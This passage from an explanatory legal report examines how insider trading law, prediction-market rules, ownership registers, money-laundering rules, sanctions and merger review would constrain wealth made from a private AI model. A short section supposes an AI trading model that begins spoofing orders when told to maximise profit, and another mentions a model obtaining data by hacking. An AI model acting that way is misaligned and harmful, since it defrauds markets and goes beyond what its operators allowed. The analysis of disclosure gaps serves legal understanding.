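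But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, and Anthropic's filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". A supplier may turn against a developer that threatens its products or whose model could expose the supplier to blame. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the Trump administration's crackdown in June 2026, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Amazon's shares did not give it a vote on whether Anthropic released the model.

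## Trading on a secret AI capability: insider trading law from Texas Gulf Sulphur to Panuwat

The holder of a private AI capability can make money without customers, suppliers or new investors by trading on knowledge of it. Suppose an unreleased model will soon take business from a listed software company. Anyone who knows this can sell the company's shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back at a lower price after the news. American law generally allows people to trade on knowledge the rest of the market lacks, unless doing so deceives someone to whom they owe a duty.

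The main rules are section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which ban fraud in connection with buying or selling a security. Neither mentions insider trading, so judges have had to decide when trading on undisclosed information is fraud.

### The ore strike at Timmins

In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, an American mining company, finished its first test hole at a site near Timmins, Ontario. The core sample was so rich in copper and zinc that none of the company's expert witnesses had ever heard of a comparable first hole. The company didn't yet own all the land, so its president ordered the exploration team to keep the result secret, even from other directors. The team concealed the hole and deliberately drilled a barren one away from the ore.

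Over the next four and a half months, while the company bought land, employees who knew about the hole and people they had allegedly tipped bought the company's shares. Together, they went from owning 1,135 shares to owning 8,235 by the end of March, along with calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price) on 12,300 more. The share price rose from about $18 when drilling of the first hole ended to $58 a month after the company announced its discovery in April 1964.

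The Second Circuit's *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968) established that anyone with material inside information must disclose it to the public or abstain from trading. The court called the company's land purchases a legitimate corporate objective and did not fault it for keeping its ore discovery secret while it made them. But the company's need for secrecy did not entitle its employees to buy shares from investors who didn't know about the ore.

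Insiders did not have to share their "educated guesses or predictions", only the basic facts from which outsiders could make their own. Whether a fact was material depended on how likely an event was and how much it would matter. The results from one drill hole were material because they raised the possibility of a huge mine, even though they didn't prove that one existed. The judges treated the insiders' own purchases as evidence of materiality, since some of the insiders had never bought the company's shares or call options before.

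The company got into trouble for a press release, issued four days before the announcement, that claimed reports of a big discovery were exaggerated. The Second Circuit sent that part of the case back to the trial judge, who later found the release misleading.

### Why an advantage is not enough

The Second Circuit reasoned that all investors should have equal access to material information. According to the SEC Historical Society, its ruling was the leading insider trading rule for the next decade. If equal access had remained the test, it would have applied to nearly anyone trading on a private AI capability. The Supreme Court replaced it with a narrower test in three cases.

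Vincent Chiarella worked for a printing firm that prepared takeover documents. The documents did not name the target companies, but he identified them, bought their shares and made about $30,000. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) the Court overturned his conviction. It held that silence is fraud only when the trader has a duty to speak, and that Chiarella had no such duty because he was a stranger to the shareholders who sold to him.

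*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) dealt with tips. A former officer of the insurer Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, an analyst, that the company was committing a massive fraud. Dirks investigated, and some of his clients sold their shares before the public found out. The Court held that someone who receives a tip inherits the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by tipping for personal benefit and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. Dirks's source wanted to expose the fraud, so Dirks inherited no duty.

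The Court widened liability again in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly trading on their information.

Two theories of liability came out of these cases. Under the classical theory, an insider who trades his own company's shares on confidential information breaches a duty to its shareholders. Under the misappropriation theory, a person who trades on someone else's confidential information breaches a duty to whoever entrusted him with it. The Court noted in *O'Hagan* that because misappropriation consists of deceiving the source, a person who tells the source he plans to trade does not violate section 10(b), though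 he may still breach a duty of loyalty under state law.

### Panuwat and "shadow trading"

An unreleased model can move the share prices of companies that had no part in making it. *SEC v. Panuwat*, the SEC's first case of what lawyers call shadow trading, concerns that kind of effect.

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a cancer drug company. In August 2016 he learned that Pfizer was likely to buy Medivation within days. Seven minutes later, according to Akin Gump's *The SEC Wins ‘Shadow Insider Trading’ Trial*, he bought options on shares of Incyte, another mid-sized cancer drug company. Incyte had no part in the deal, but a high price for Medivation would make similar companies look like takeover targets. Incyte's shares rose about 8 per cent when Pfizer announced the purchase, and Panuwat made about $107,000.

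The SEC sued him in 2021. It had to identify a duty he had broken, and relied mainly on Medivation's insider trading policy. The policy barred employees from using confidential information to trade in Medivation's shares or those of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that Incyte was none of these, because the two companies made different drugs for different cancers. Judge William Orrick took "including" to mean that the list only gave examples. He also let the jury find a duty in the trust an employer places in anyone it gives its secrets to.

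Panuwat also disputed that news about Medivation could be material to Incyte. Orrick had ruled early in the case that section 10(b) covers "any security" and that information can be material to more than one company, according to Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory*. In April 2024, after an eight-day trial, the jury found Panuwat liable. That September, Orrick upheld the verdict and imposed the maximum civil penalty of $321,197.40, three times Panuwat's profit, as Proskauer's *Court Upholds SEC’s Victory in “Shadow Trading” Case* (2024) reports.

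Three Ninth Circuit judges heard Panuwat's appeal on 11 June 2026. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that Judge Lawrence VanDyke thought the policy unambiguously favoured Panuwat and called the SEC's argument "very fuzzy". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought that the people who drafted the policy "knew what they were doing" when they extended it to other companies. The law firm expects that Panuwat can at most win a new trial. The court had not ruled by November, more than ten years after his trade. If it rules for the SEC, it will be the first federal appeals court to recognise shadow trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

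The theory's main weakness as a restraint on AI insiders is that the employer writes the policy. A developer could ban its staff from trading in any company its models might affect, or only from trading in its own shares. If VanDyke's reading prevails, the narrower policy might leave employees free to trade in everything else.

### When news of a model is material

Suppose Ana, the engineer from the earlier example, knows that her employer has a 40 per cent chance of releasing a new coding model, and that a release would cut the software company's share price by 20 per cent. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the Supreme Court adopted the Second Circuit's test for whether a possible event is material, which weighs its probability against its magnitude. Here the expected fall is 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent. The Court set no numerical threshold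 and asked whether a reasonable investor would think the fact important. An expected fall of 8 per cent is several times what a large company's shares move on an ordinary day, so Ana's knowledge is very probably material.

The calculation assumes that investors suspect nothing. If they already see a 25 per cent chance of a release, the share trades at $95, and Ana's better estimate implies a fall of only about 3 per cent. Once her employer sets a launch date and the chance approaches 100 per cent, she can foresee a fall from $95 to $80, or about 16 per cent. Knowing about the launch decision can therefore be worth much more than knowing that the model exists.

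### Four traders

If Ana shorts the software company, she is in much the same position as Panuwat. Her confidentiality agreement or her employer's trading policy creates the duty, and she breaches it by trading in secret. Prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, and federal sentencing guidelines tie the severity of insider trading to the trader's gain, which makes trading more dangerous than copying files as Ding did.

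The civil penalties also go beyond handing back the profit. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the SEC can recover a wrongdoer's profits without proving that investors lost money, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement For SEC Disgorgement*. If Ana gains G, a court can take G back and add a penalty of 3G. Paying 4G in total deters her if she thinks her chance of being caught is more than one in four. It doesn't deter people who think they can avoid being caught by trading through a hidden account.

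Ben, the executive, owes the same duty, but he can ask for permission. If he tells the board exactly what he plans and its disinterested directors approve, he deceives nobody, and the misappropriation theory probably no longer applies. He still owes the company his fiduciary duty. Permission would not let him use secrets to trade the developer's own shares, because he owes a duty to the shareholders on the other side of the trade.

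The developer can trade on the same news with its own money, because it owes the software company's shareholders no duty and the secret is its own. It can short the software company, release the model and keep the profit. Its position resembles that of Texas Gulf Sulphur when it bought land from people who did not know about the ore.

Dan has no contact with the developer. He studies its job advertisements and chip orders, concludes that a coding model is coming, and shorts the same shares. He is free to do so, however accurate his guess. If Ana instead tipped him for money or as a gift to a friend, both could be liable. But if Cara, the researcher who warned about Ben, told Dan about the model only to expose a danger, *Dirks* suggests he could trade on what she said.

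Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is an example of trading on a view rather than a secret. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that the race to build it would require huge amounts of chips and electricity. He then started an investment fund of the same name to bet on these ideas. Anyone could read the essay and make the same trades. A former employee can lawfully bet on rising demand for chips, but must still keep the old employer's secrets, so trading on its unannounced chip order may be illegal.

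### Prediction markets

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let traders bet on a model's release more directly than shares do. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, such as a developer releasing a model by a certain date. In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee over such trading, and The Information also reported the dismissal. According to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI acted under its own policy and did not name the employee or describe the trades.

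The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts as swaps, a kind of derivative. Its Rule 180.1 follows the wording of Rule 10b-5, but these contracts have no shareholders to whom an insider could owe a duty. The CFTC therefore has to use the misappropriation theory, as National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains.

Prosecutors brought the first criminal case in April 2026, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army soldier. He allegedly bet $33,034 using classified knowledge of the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and made a profit of $409,881, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*. In May they charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer who allegedly looked up the company's unpublished list of the year's most-searched people. He risked about $2.7 million trading on it and made about $1.2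 million, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets*.

Spagnuolo's case is the closest to that of an engineer who bets on a model launch. Prosecutors rely on Google's confidentiality rules, but they also stress that the list was commercially valuable to Google. According to National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs*, this may leave open whether a confidentiality policy is enough by itself. Commercial value also matters to the wire fraud charge, which carries up to 20 years in prison, because an appeals court held in 2025 that business secrets count as property only if they have commercial value to their owner. An unreleased model's abilities would surely meet that test.

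On 26 October 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the case against Van Dyke and held that the reasoning of *O'Hagan* applies to commodities law. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) notes that the judge left for trial whether his contracts were swaps. A contract generally counts as a swap only if the event it depends on has potential economic consequences. A major model launch plainly has them, but the ranking of Google searches may not. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue instead that he traded outside the United States. He allegedly lived in Switzerland and used Polymarket, which was supposed to exclude American customers.

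Outsiders can spot these trades quickly. Mondaq's *Betting On Trouble* reports that observers flagged suspicious bets on Maduro within hours of the operation because Polymarket's trades leave a permanent public record. Google, by contrast, took nineteen months to notice Ding's copying. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said about 100 people complained within minutes when former congressman George Santos traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, according to The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026). Mansour has an interest in saying his market is easy to police, and these examples include only trades that people noticed, so they don't show how many go undetected.

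The CFTC charged Santos with manipulation for allegedly making misleading statements about his plans, and he settled. It didn't accuse him of insider trading, because the information was his own. Similarly, a developer that bets on its own launch date misappropriates nothing, but it could be liable if it misleads the market about the date. Some platforms ban a wider range of trading than the government could prosecute, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026).

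### Manipulation and the reports that reveal size

Even traders who owe nobody a duty may not manipulate prices. The 1934 Act forbids trading to create a false impression of activity, or to push a price up or down to draw others in. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others misjudge demand. In August 2026 a Las Vegas trader agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle SEC claims that he made more than $1.1 million by spoofing over four years (Price, 2026, *Nev. Trader To Pay SEC $1.5M To End Spoofing Claims*).

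These rules depend heavily on intent, so they are hard to apply when an AI system chooses the trades. If a developer tells its model to maximise profit and the model starts to spoof, prosecutors would have to show that a person meant the orders to deceive. For some civil charges, recklessness is enough, so a developer that ignored warning signs would have a weaker defence.

It is not deceptive for a developer to short a competitor and then release a better product, if the product is real. Courts disagree about whether a trader's purpose alone can make genuine trades manipulative, so the developer would still face some legal risk. It would be fraud for the developer to announce a model it did not have in order to push the competitor's shares down.

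Other rules make large positions visible or limit them. The table gives the main ones as they stood in 2025.

| Rule | Who must comply | Threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D or 13G | Any person or company that beneficially owns shares in a listed company | More than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. An investor who wants influence must report within five business days. | Any number of smaller stakes, and most derivatives that pay only in cash |
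| Form 13F | Managers of other people's money, and companies that invest their own | $100 million in US-listed shares and certain related securities, reported within 45 days of the end of each quarter | Individuals who invest their own money directly, and short sales |
| Form 4 | Directors, officers and owners of more than 10 per cent of a listed company | Almost any trade in that company's shares, reported within two business days | Trades in other companies |
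| Federal position limits | Speculators in 25 agricultural, energy and metal futures and linked contracts | Varies by commodity, for example 1,200 corn contracts (6 million bushels) in the delivery month | Shares, and positions that hedge a real business risk |

A developer could own 4.9 per cent of each of a hundred companies without filing a Schedule 13D. Its Form 13F would list the stakes, but a position it opened on the first day of a quarter could stay out of public view for about four and a half months, slightly longer than METR's doubling time. Ben would not have to file Form 13F if he invested only his own money in his own name. In 2023 the SEC adopted a monthly report for managers with large short positions, but it has repeatedly postponed the start date.

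### How far a developer can trade on its own model's forecasts

A developer that trades for its own account on its model's share price forecasts is mostly within the law. If the model works from public data, its output is an educated guess of the kind that Texas Gulf Sulphur's insiders could have kept to themselves. Investment funds already trade on private forecasts from their own software, and having much better forecasts doesn't give a developer a new duty to the people it trades against.

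The legal limits depend largely on where the model gets its information. A developer that sells access to its models may receive customers' draft accounts and merger plans. If it promised to keep them confidential and then used them to trade, it would misappropriate them, as O'Hagan misappropriated his client's plans. Rule 14e-3 is stricter for takeover bids. Once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards a public offer for a company's shares, the rule forbids anyone else to trade on non-public information that they know or should know came from either side, even if they owe no duty.

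If someone trades on information that a model obtained by hacking, liability for securities fraud may depend on how the model gained access. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit considered a trader accused of hacking into a computer to read a company's results early. It held that he could be liable without owing anyone a duty if he had gained access by pretending to be someone else. It doubted that merely exploiting a weakness in the code would count as deception. Either kind of break-in would still violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

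The developer also can't use its secrets to trade in its own shares. If it bought back stock before announcing a breakthrough, it would be in the same position as Texas Gulf Sulphur's employees. The rule applies to private companies too, and it will affect more shareholders once developers list on a stock exchange.

Insider trading law thus constrains employees much more than the company they work for. It gives Ana good reason not to trade on her employer's model, but leaves the developer free to make the same trade with far more capital. The main limit on the developer's profit is how much it can buy or sell before its own orders move the price.

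## Hidden wealth: company ownership registers, money-laundering rules and sanctions

Trading profits have to be kept somewhere, in a bank account, a company or a digital wallet, and three kinds of rules help governments find out whose they are. Ownership registers record a company's beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it, even if the papers name someone else. Money-laundering rules require banks to check their customers and report suspicions. Sanctions freeze the property of listed people. These rules target money that came from crime or belongs to a listed person, and they don't limit how rich anyone may become. A fortune made lawfully with a private capability therefore meets far less resistance than a smaller one made by hacking.

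### What the Corporate Transparency Act required

Most American states register a company without asking who really owns it. Some of these companies are shells, which exist only on paper to hold assets or other businesses. Shell companies are legal and usually have ordinary purposes, as The Bulwark's *Trump’s Gift to the Money Launderers* acknowledges, but investigators may struggle to tell whose money is moving through them.

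The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, required companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control over them. Companies had to provide each person's name, birth date, address and identity document. The register was confidential and existed mainly for law enforcement. Wilful failure to report could bring up to two years in prison.

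Congress exempted 23 kinds of organisation from reporting their owners, including any company with an office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in sales in the United States. A frontier developer would have been exempt. A small company that Ben had set up to profit from his employer's model probably would have had to report. Its entry would have helped the police but not his employer's directors, who could not have searched the register.

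### How the Treasury emptied the register

The Corporate Transparency Act's reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. A federal judge in Alabama held the Act unconstitutional that March, but his order protected only the plaintiffs. In December a judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide, four weeks before most companies had to file. The Supreme Court suspended that order on 23 January 2025, and a second Texas order, against the rule, stopped applying on 18 February.

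Companies then had until 21 March to report. But on 2 March the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the Act against American citizens and domestic companies, and on 26 March it issued an interim rule exempting them, without first consulting the public.

The Act allows the Treasury secretary to exempt a class of companies if reports from them would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" to law enforcement, and if the attorney general and the homeland security secretary agree in writing. Secretary Scott Bessent used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered there still had to report, but could leave out their American owners.

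FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) defended the change mainly by citing the cost of reporting. The bureau had estimated that first reports would take $21.7 billion of labour in the first year, roughly $680 per company, and most of the companies were honest small businesses. It admitted that it had not yet done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information, and pointed out that banks would still ask companies about their owners.

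In August 2026 the Treasury made permanent the exemption of US companies and US persons from beneficial ownership reporting. About 20,000 companies are still covered, or 0.06 per cent of the original total, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN also plans to delete the information Americans have already reported.

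Meanwhile the Act itself survived in court. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that it was a proper use of Congress's power over commerce and did not authorise unreasonable searches (Hardy, Granwell and Danch 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*). The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the case. After three extensions of its deadline, the government responded on 21 August, a week after the final rule took effect (U.S. Supreme Court 2026, *No. 25-1201*). It defended the Act, but also argued that the case might be moot because the rule had exempted the people challenging it (Hunton, *Corporate Transparency Act Update*). On 5 October the Court declined to hear this case and a similar one (Pinner 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*).

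So the Act is valid but applies to almost nobody. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption. They mainly argue that the power to exempt a class of companies doesn't extend to exempting more than 99.9 per cent of them. The Treasury can answer that the Act lets it exempt "any" class, with no limit on size. The states' second argument, that the Treasury gave too little reason for abandoning its earlier findings, may be easier to win, given what FinCEN admitted about its analysis. Congress could settle the dispute by amending the Act, but Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026) describes this as unlikely before the new Congress convenes in January.

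Deleting the reports already collected may matter more than the exemption, because a later administration can restore the reporting duty but would have to collect the information again. National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* reports that FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027 and has promised to announce when it is done. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has started. Two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, filed their own suit in November to save about 15 million reports. They argue that a register has to collect names before anyone needs them, since the police cannot know in advance which companies will matter. Without a register, investigators must subpoena one bank after another.

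The prosecutors' complaint also raises the possibility of regulatory capture. On 1 March 2025 a comedian asked Elon Musk on X to have the rule scrapped, and Musk replied, "I can look into it." The Treasury suspended enforcement the next day. At the time, Musk led the administration's cost-cutting programme and owned xAI. Three Democratic members of Congress later wrote that he used "a network of dozens of secretive companies" that might have had to report, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. This is weak evidence that he caused the change. Republicans had introduced a bill to repeal the Act in January, and FinCEN had said in February that it was reconsidering the deadlines. The Treasury did not answer when CBS News asked whether Musk had contacted it. Regardless of Musk's role, three members of the cabinet suspended a disclosure law for nearly every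 company in the country within weeks, while the challenge to their decision may take years.

### Registers in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU have kept their registers, but disagree about who should see them.

| Register | Who must report | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 32 million companies | Law enforcement and certain other officials, and banks with the customer's consent |
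| United States, 2026 | About 20,000 foreign companies, for their foreign owners only | The same |
| United Kingdom | Most British companies since 2016, and foreign companies that own British land since 2022 | Anyone, mostly free of charge |
| European Union | Companies in every member state | Officials, banks and others with a duty to check customers, and people with a "legitimate interest" |

A public register lets journalists and competitors look for errors, but its value depends on the accuracy of its entries. For years, Britain's registrar published what companies told it without checking. It began requiring directors and major owners to prove their identity only in November 2025.

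In 2018 the EU required its member states to open their registers of company owners to the public. A Luxembourg company and an individual owner challenged this in court, and on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down public access. The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim, but found that letting anyone with an internet connection see a person's holdings seriously interfered with the rights to privacy and data protection, and went further than the aim required. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days.

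The court said that journalists and campaign groups that work against money laundering have a legitimate interest, and a 2024 directive gives them a right of access. This seems a reasonable compromise, since wealthy people have reason to fear kidnappers and stalkers. But a person must already have a recognised reason to look, so someone worried about lawful concentration of power rather than crime may not qualify.

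### What banks and crypto firms must do

FinCEN's exemption leaves banks as the main American check on who owns a company. When a company opens an account, the bank must identify each person who owns 25 per cent or more of it, and one person who runs it. The bank therefore gets a name even when nobody owns 25 per cent, as in a firm with five equal partners. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN must still revise this rule to fit the smaller register.

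Banks must also monitor their customers' transactions. If a transaction of $5,000 or more appears to involve illegal funds or to have no lawful purpose, the bank must usually send FinCEN a suspicious activity report within 30 days, and may not tell the customer. American financial firms file more than four million of these reports a year. A sudden fortune could well prompt one, but that would not freeze the money or oblige anyone to investigate. A customer who can show audited accounts and sales contracts has little to fear from a report.

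Crypto exchanges that serve Americans have similar duties, and must pass on the names of sender and recipient with transfers of $3,000 or more. Binance, the largest exchange, pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. FinCEN found that Binance had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. These duties apply to firms that handle other people's money, so no such firm monitors someone who holds the keys to his own bitcoin, though bitcoin's public ledger records every transfer.

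### Fifteen billion dollars in bitcoin

On 14 October 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges of wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy against Chen Zhi, the founder of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. They alleged that the group had run compounds where captive workers tricked people around the world into fake investments. Prosecutors also asked a court to forfeit 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the government already held. The Justice Department called it the largest forfeiture action in its history. Prince Group denied the allegations.

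The alleged scheme had run for roughly a decade, since about 2015. The bitcoin had been visible for years on the public ledger, which shows addresses but not names. In August 2025 the analysis firm Arkham reported that nearly the same number of coins had apparently been stolen from a mining business called LuBian in December 2020, when they were worth $3.5 billion. Prosecutors linked LuBian to Chen. They did not explain how the government had obtained the coins, and a Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused it of hacking them.

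A criminal investigation exposed this fortune, and in the public account ownership registers and bank reports played little part. Investigators could work from defrauded victims, including some in Brooklyn, and from records of his wallets that, according to the indictment, Chen kept himself. With a lawful fortune, there are no defrauded victims to complain, and prosecutors have no reason to search for such records.

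Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China, which makes an American trial unlikely. The forfeiture case does not depend on one, because it is a lawsuit against the property. The government has to show that the bitcoin was more likely than not the proceeds of crime or involved in laundering them, and anyone with a claim to it can contest this. The court must still decide who owns the coins, so the 2025 announcement did not make them the government's property.

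Civil forfeiture solves part of the problem that Ding's case raised, where a thief with enough money could have stayed abroad. The government can take the money without arresting the thief, provided it can get hold of the money.

### Cutting off banks and freezing property

The criminal case was part of a joint action. On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned 146 people and organisations connected with Prince Group. Britain also sanctioned Chen and froze London properties, including an office building worth about £100 million.

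Sanctions work much faster than a prosecution because the government needs no trial and gives no warning. Once the Treasury blocks a person, Americans may not deal with him, and his property within American reach is frozen. An entity is also blocked, even if it is on no list, when blocked people own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. The Treasury adds their shares together, so a company is blocked if one blocked person owns 30 per cent and another owns 25 per cent. A single blocked owner with 49 per cent doesn't trigger the American rule, even if he runs the company. British and EU sanctions can also reach companies that a listed person controls.

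Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, the Treasury can also cut off a whole institution by finding that a foreign bank is a "primary money laundering concern" and forbidding American banks to hold accounts for it. In October 2025 it did this to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that it accused of laundering at least $4 billion. Even proposing a ban can be enough to make a bank fail. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed one against ABLV, one of Latvia's biggest banks. Its customers withdrew their deposits, and European regulators declared it failing within two weeks.

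These powers are strong, but they are directed at foreign targets. Section 311 covers foreign institutions and places, and certain types of transaction or account involving them. The main sanctions statute requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury could therefore act quickly against a foreign buyer of stolen AI secrets, as it did in 2026 against a Russian broker that had bought the hacking tools Peter Williams stole from L3Harris. It would be much harder to use these powers against an American founder's domestic assets.

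### The same model, two kinds of income

Suppose a developer's unreleased model finds a flaw in an exchange's software. The developer reports it and collects a $1 million reward. If its bank asks where the money came from, the developer can provide a letter from the exchange.

Suppose Ana, an engineer at the developer, uses the flaw to take $100 million. This is computer fraud and wire fraud. Each later bank transaction that uses more than $10,000 of the proceeds can be a separate crime, with up to ten years in prison, even if she was not trying to hide anything. The government can confiscate whatever she buys with the money, along with any increase in its value. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the gain. Banks are also unwilling to handle the money, because an employee who knowingly helps her commits the same crime.

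American money-laundering law treats money as criminal proceeds only if it comes from an offence on a list called "specified unlawful activity".

| Source of the profit | Criminal proceeds? | Who can go after the money |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the model, or trading on its forecasts from public data | No | Nobody, under these rules |
| An executive's private use of the model, with the board's informed approval | No | Nobody, under these rules |
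| The same use without approval | Not for a breach of fiduciary duty alone, but yes if prosecutors can prove fraud | The company or its shareholders, and prosecutors if there was fraud |
| Insider trading, hacking, or theft of trade secrets | Yes | Prosecutors, who can add laundering charges and seek forfeiture |
| Dealing with a sanctioned buyer | Yes, if wilful | Prosecutors and the Treasury |

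There is a good case for drawing the line between illicit and lawful wealth. A bank clerk can ask whether money is stolen, but has no basis for deciding whether a lawful business has become too powerful. An official could also use a general power to freeze legitimate wealth to punish opponents.

Ownership records are useful for more than catching criminals, because the officials who review mergers and enforce campaign finance law also need to know when several companies belong to the same person. Reports of large shareholdings show this only for listed companies. For private companies, officials now depend mostly on what those companies tell them and on records they can demand once they suspect a connection.

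## Buying other companies: Nvidia, Hugging Face and merger review

A founder or developer with a lawful fortune can use it to buy other companies. For large purchases, American law requires the buyer to notify the government and wait before completing the deal. Merger review is therefore a form of advance approval, but a weak one, because officials can't forbid a deal themselves and have to persuade a judge that it would harm competition in a particular market.

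### How merger review works

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies to report large deals in advance to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and either agency may review them. The 2026 reporting threshold is $133.9 million, according to JD Supra's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). Deals between that amount and $535.5 million must be reported only if the companies are above a certain size. Company size doesn't matter above $535.5 million, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*, so a deal like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor qualifies on price alone.

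After filing, the companies normally wait 30 days. If officials still have concerns, they issue a "second request" for documents and data. Complying usually takes months and can cost the companies millions of dollars in legal fees, and the deal can't close until 30 days after they finish. In July 2026 the Justice Department said it would again ask for the most important documents first, so that it could drop harmless cases sooner, according to Mondaq's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*.

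Only 41 of the 1,944 deals that the agencies counted in fiscal year 2025, or 2.1 per cent, drew a second request. Most buyers pay a fee and wait a month. Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* lists 18 enforcement actions, several of which ended with the companies abandoning or restructuring the deal.

To stop a deal, an agency must show that the deal violates section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which prohibits acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government needs to show only that harm is probable. It must also identify the market where the harm would occur. The FTC used to bring some merger cases before its own administrative judges, but it now goes only to federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

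A company that skips the filing or closes early owes up to $53,088 for each day of the violation, as of 2025. A full year at that rate would cost about $19.4 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the price of a $5 billion company. The penalty alone would hardly deter a rich buyer, but a judge can also make the buyer sell what it bought. Few sellers or lenders would risk taking part in an illegal closing.

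Federal clearance doesn't prevent states or private companies from suing over a merger, so even a buyer with political allies in Washington can face a challenge from state attorneys general. Several states challenged Paramount's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery after federal officials cleared it. In July 2026 Paramount agreed to hold off on the purchase until as late as June 2027, although from October the delay would cost it $650 million a quarter in payments to Warner's shareholders. The states have since settled, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. The broadcaster Nexstar had already bought its rival TEGNA when states and the television company DIRECTV won an order keeping the two businesses apart until trial, according to Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026).

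### What officials learn in the first month

Officials rely largely on the notification form to choose which deals to investigate. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer form, which it estimated would cost companies three times as much to complete. Business groups sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal judge in Texas struck the form down. He held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and not shown that the benefits justified the cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*.

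The FTC could not name one illegal merger that the old form had missed, according to Mondaq's *Old HSR Form Returns as Fifth Circuit Rejects FTC's Bid* (2026). That is a fair criticism of an expensive rule, but it is hard to answer because officials may never have examined the mergers that the old form failed to flag.

On 19 March the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, refused to keep the longer form in force during the appeal, so companies are using the old form again. The appeal is on hold until 31 December while the agencies consider a replacement, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

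### Nvidia and Hugging Face

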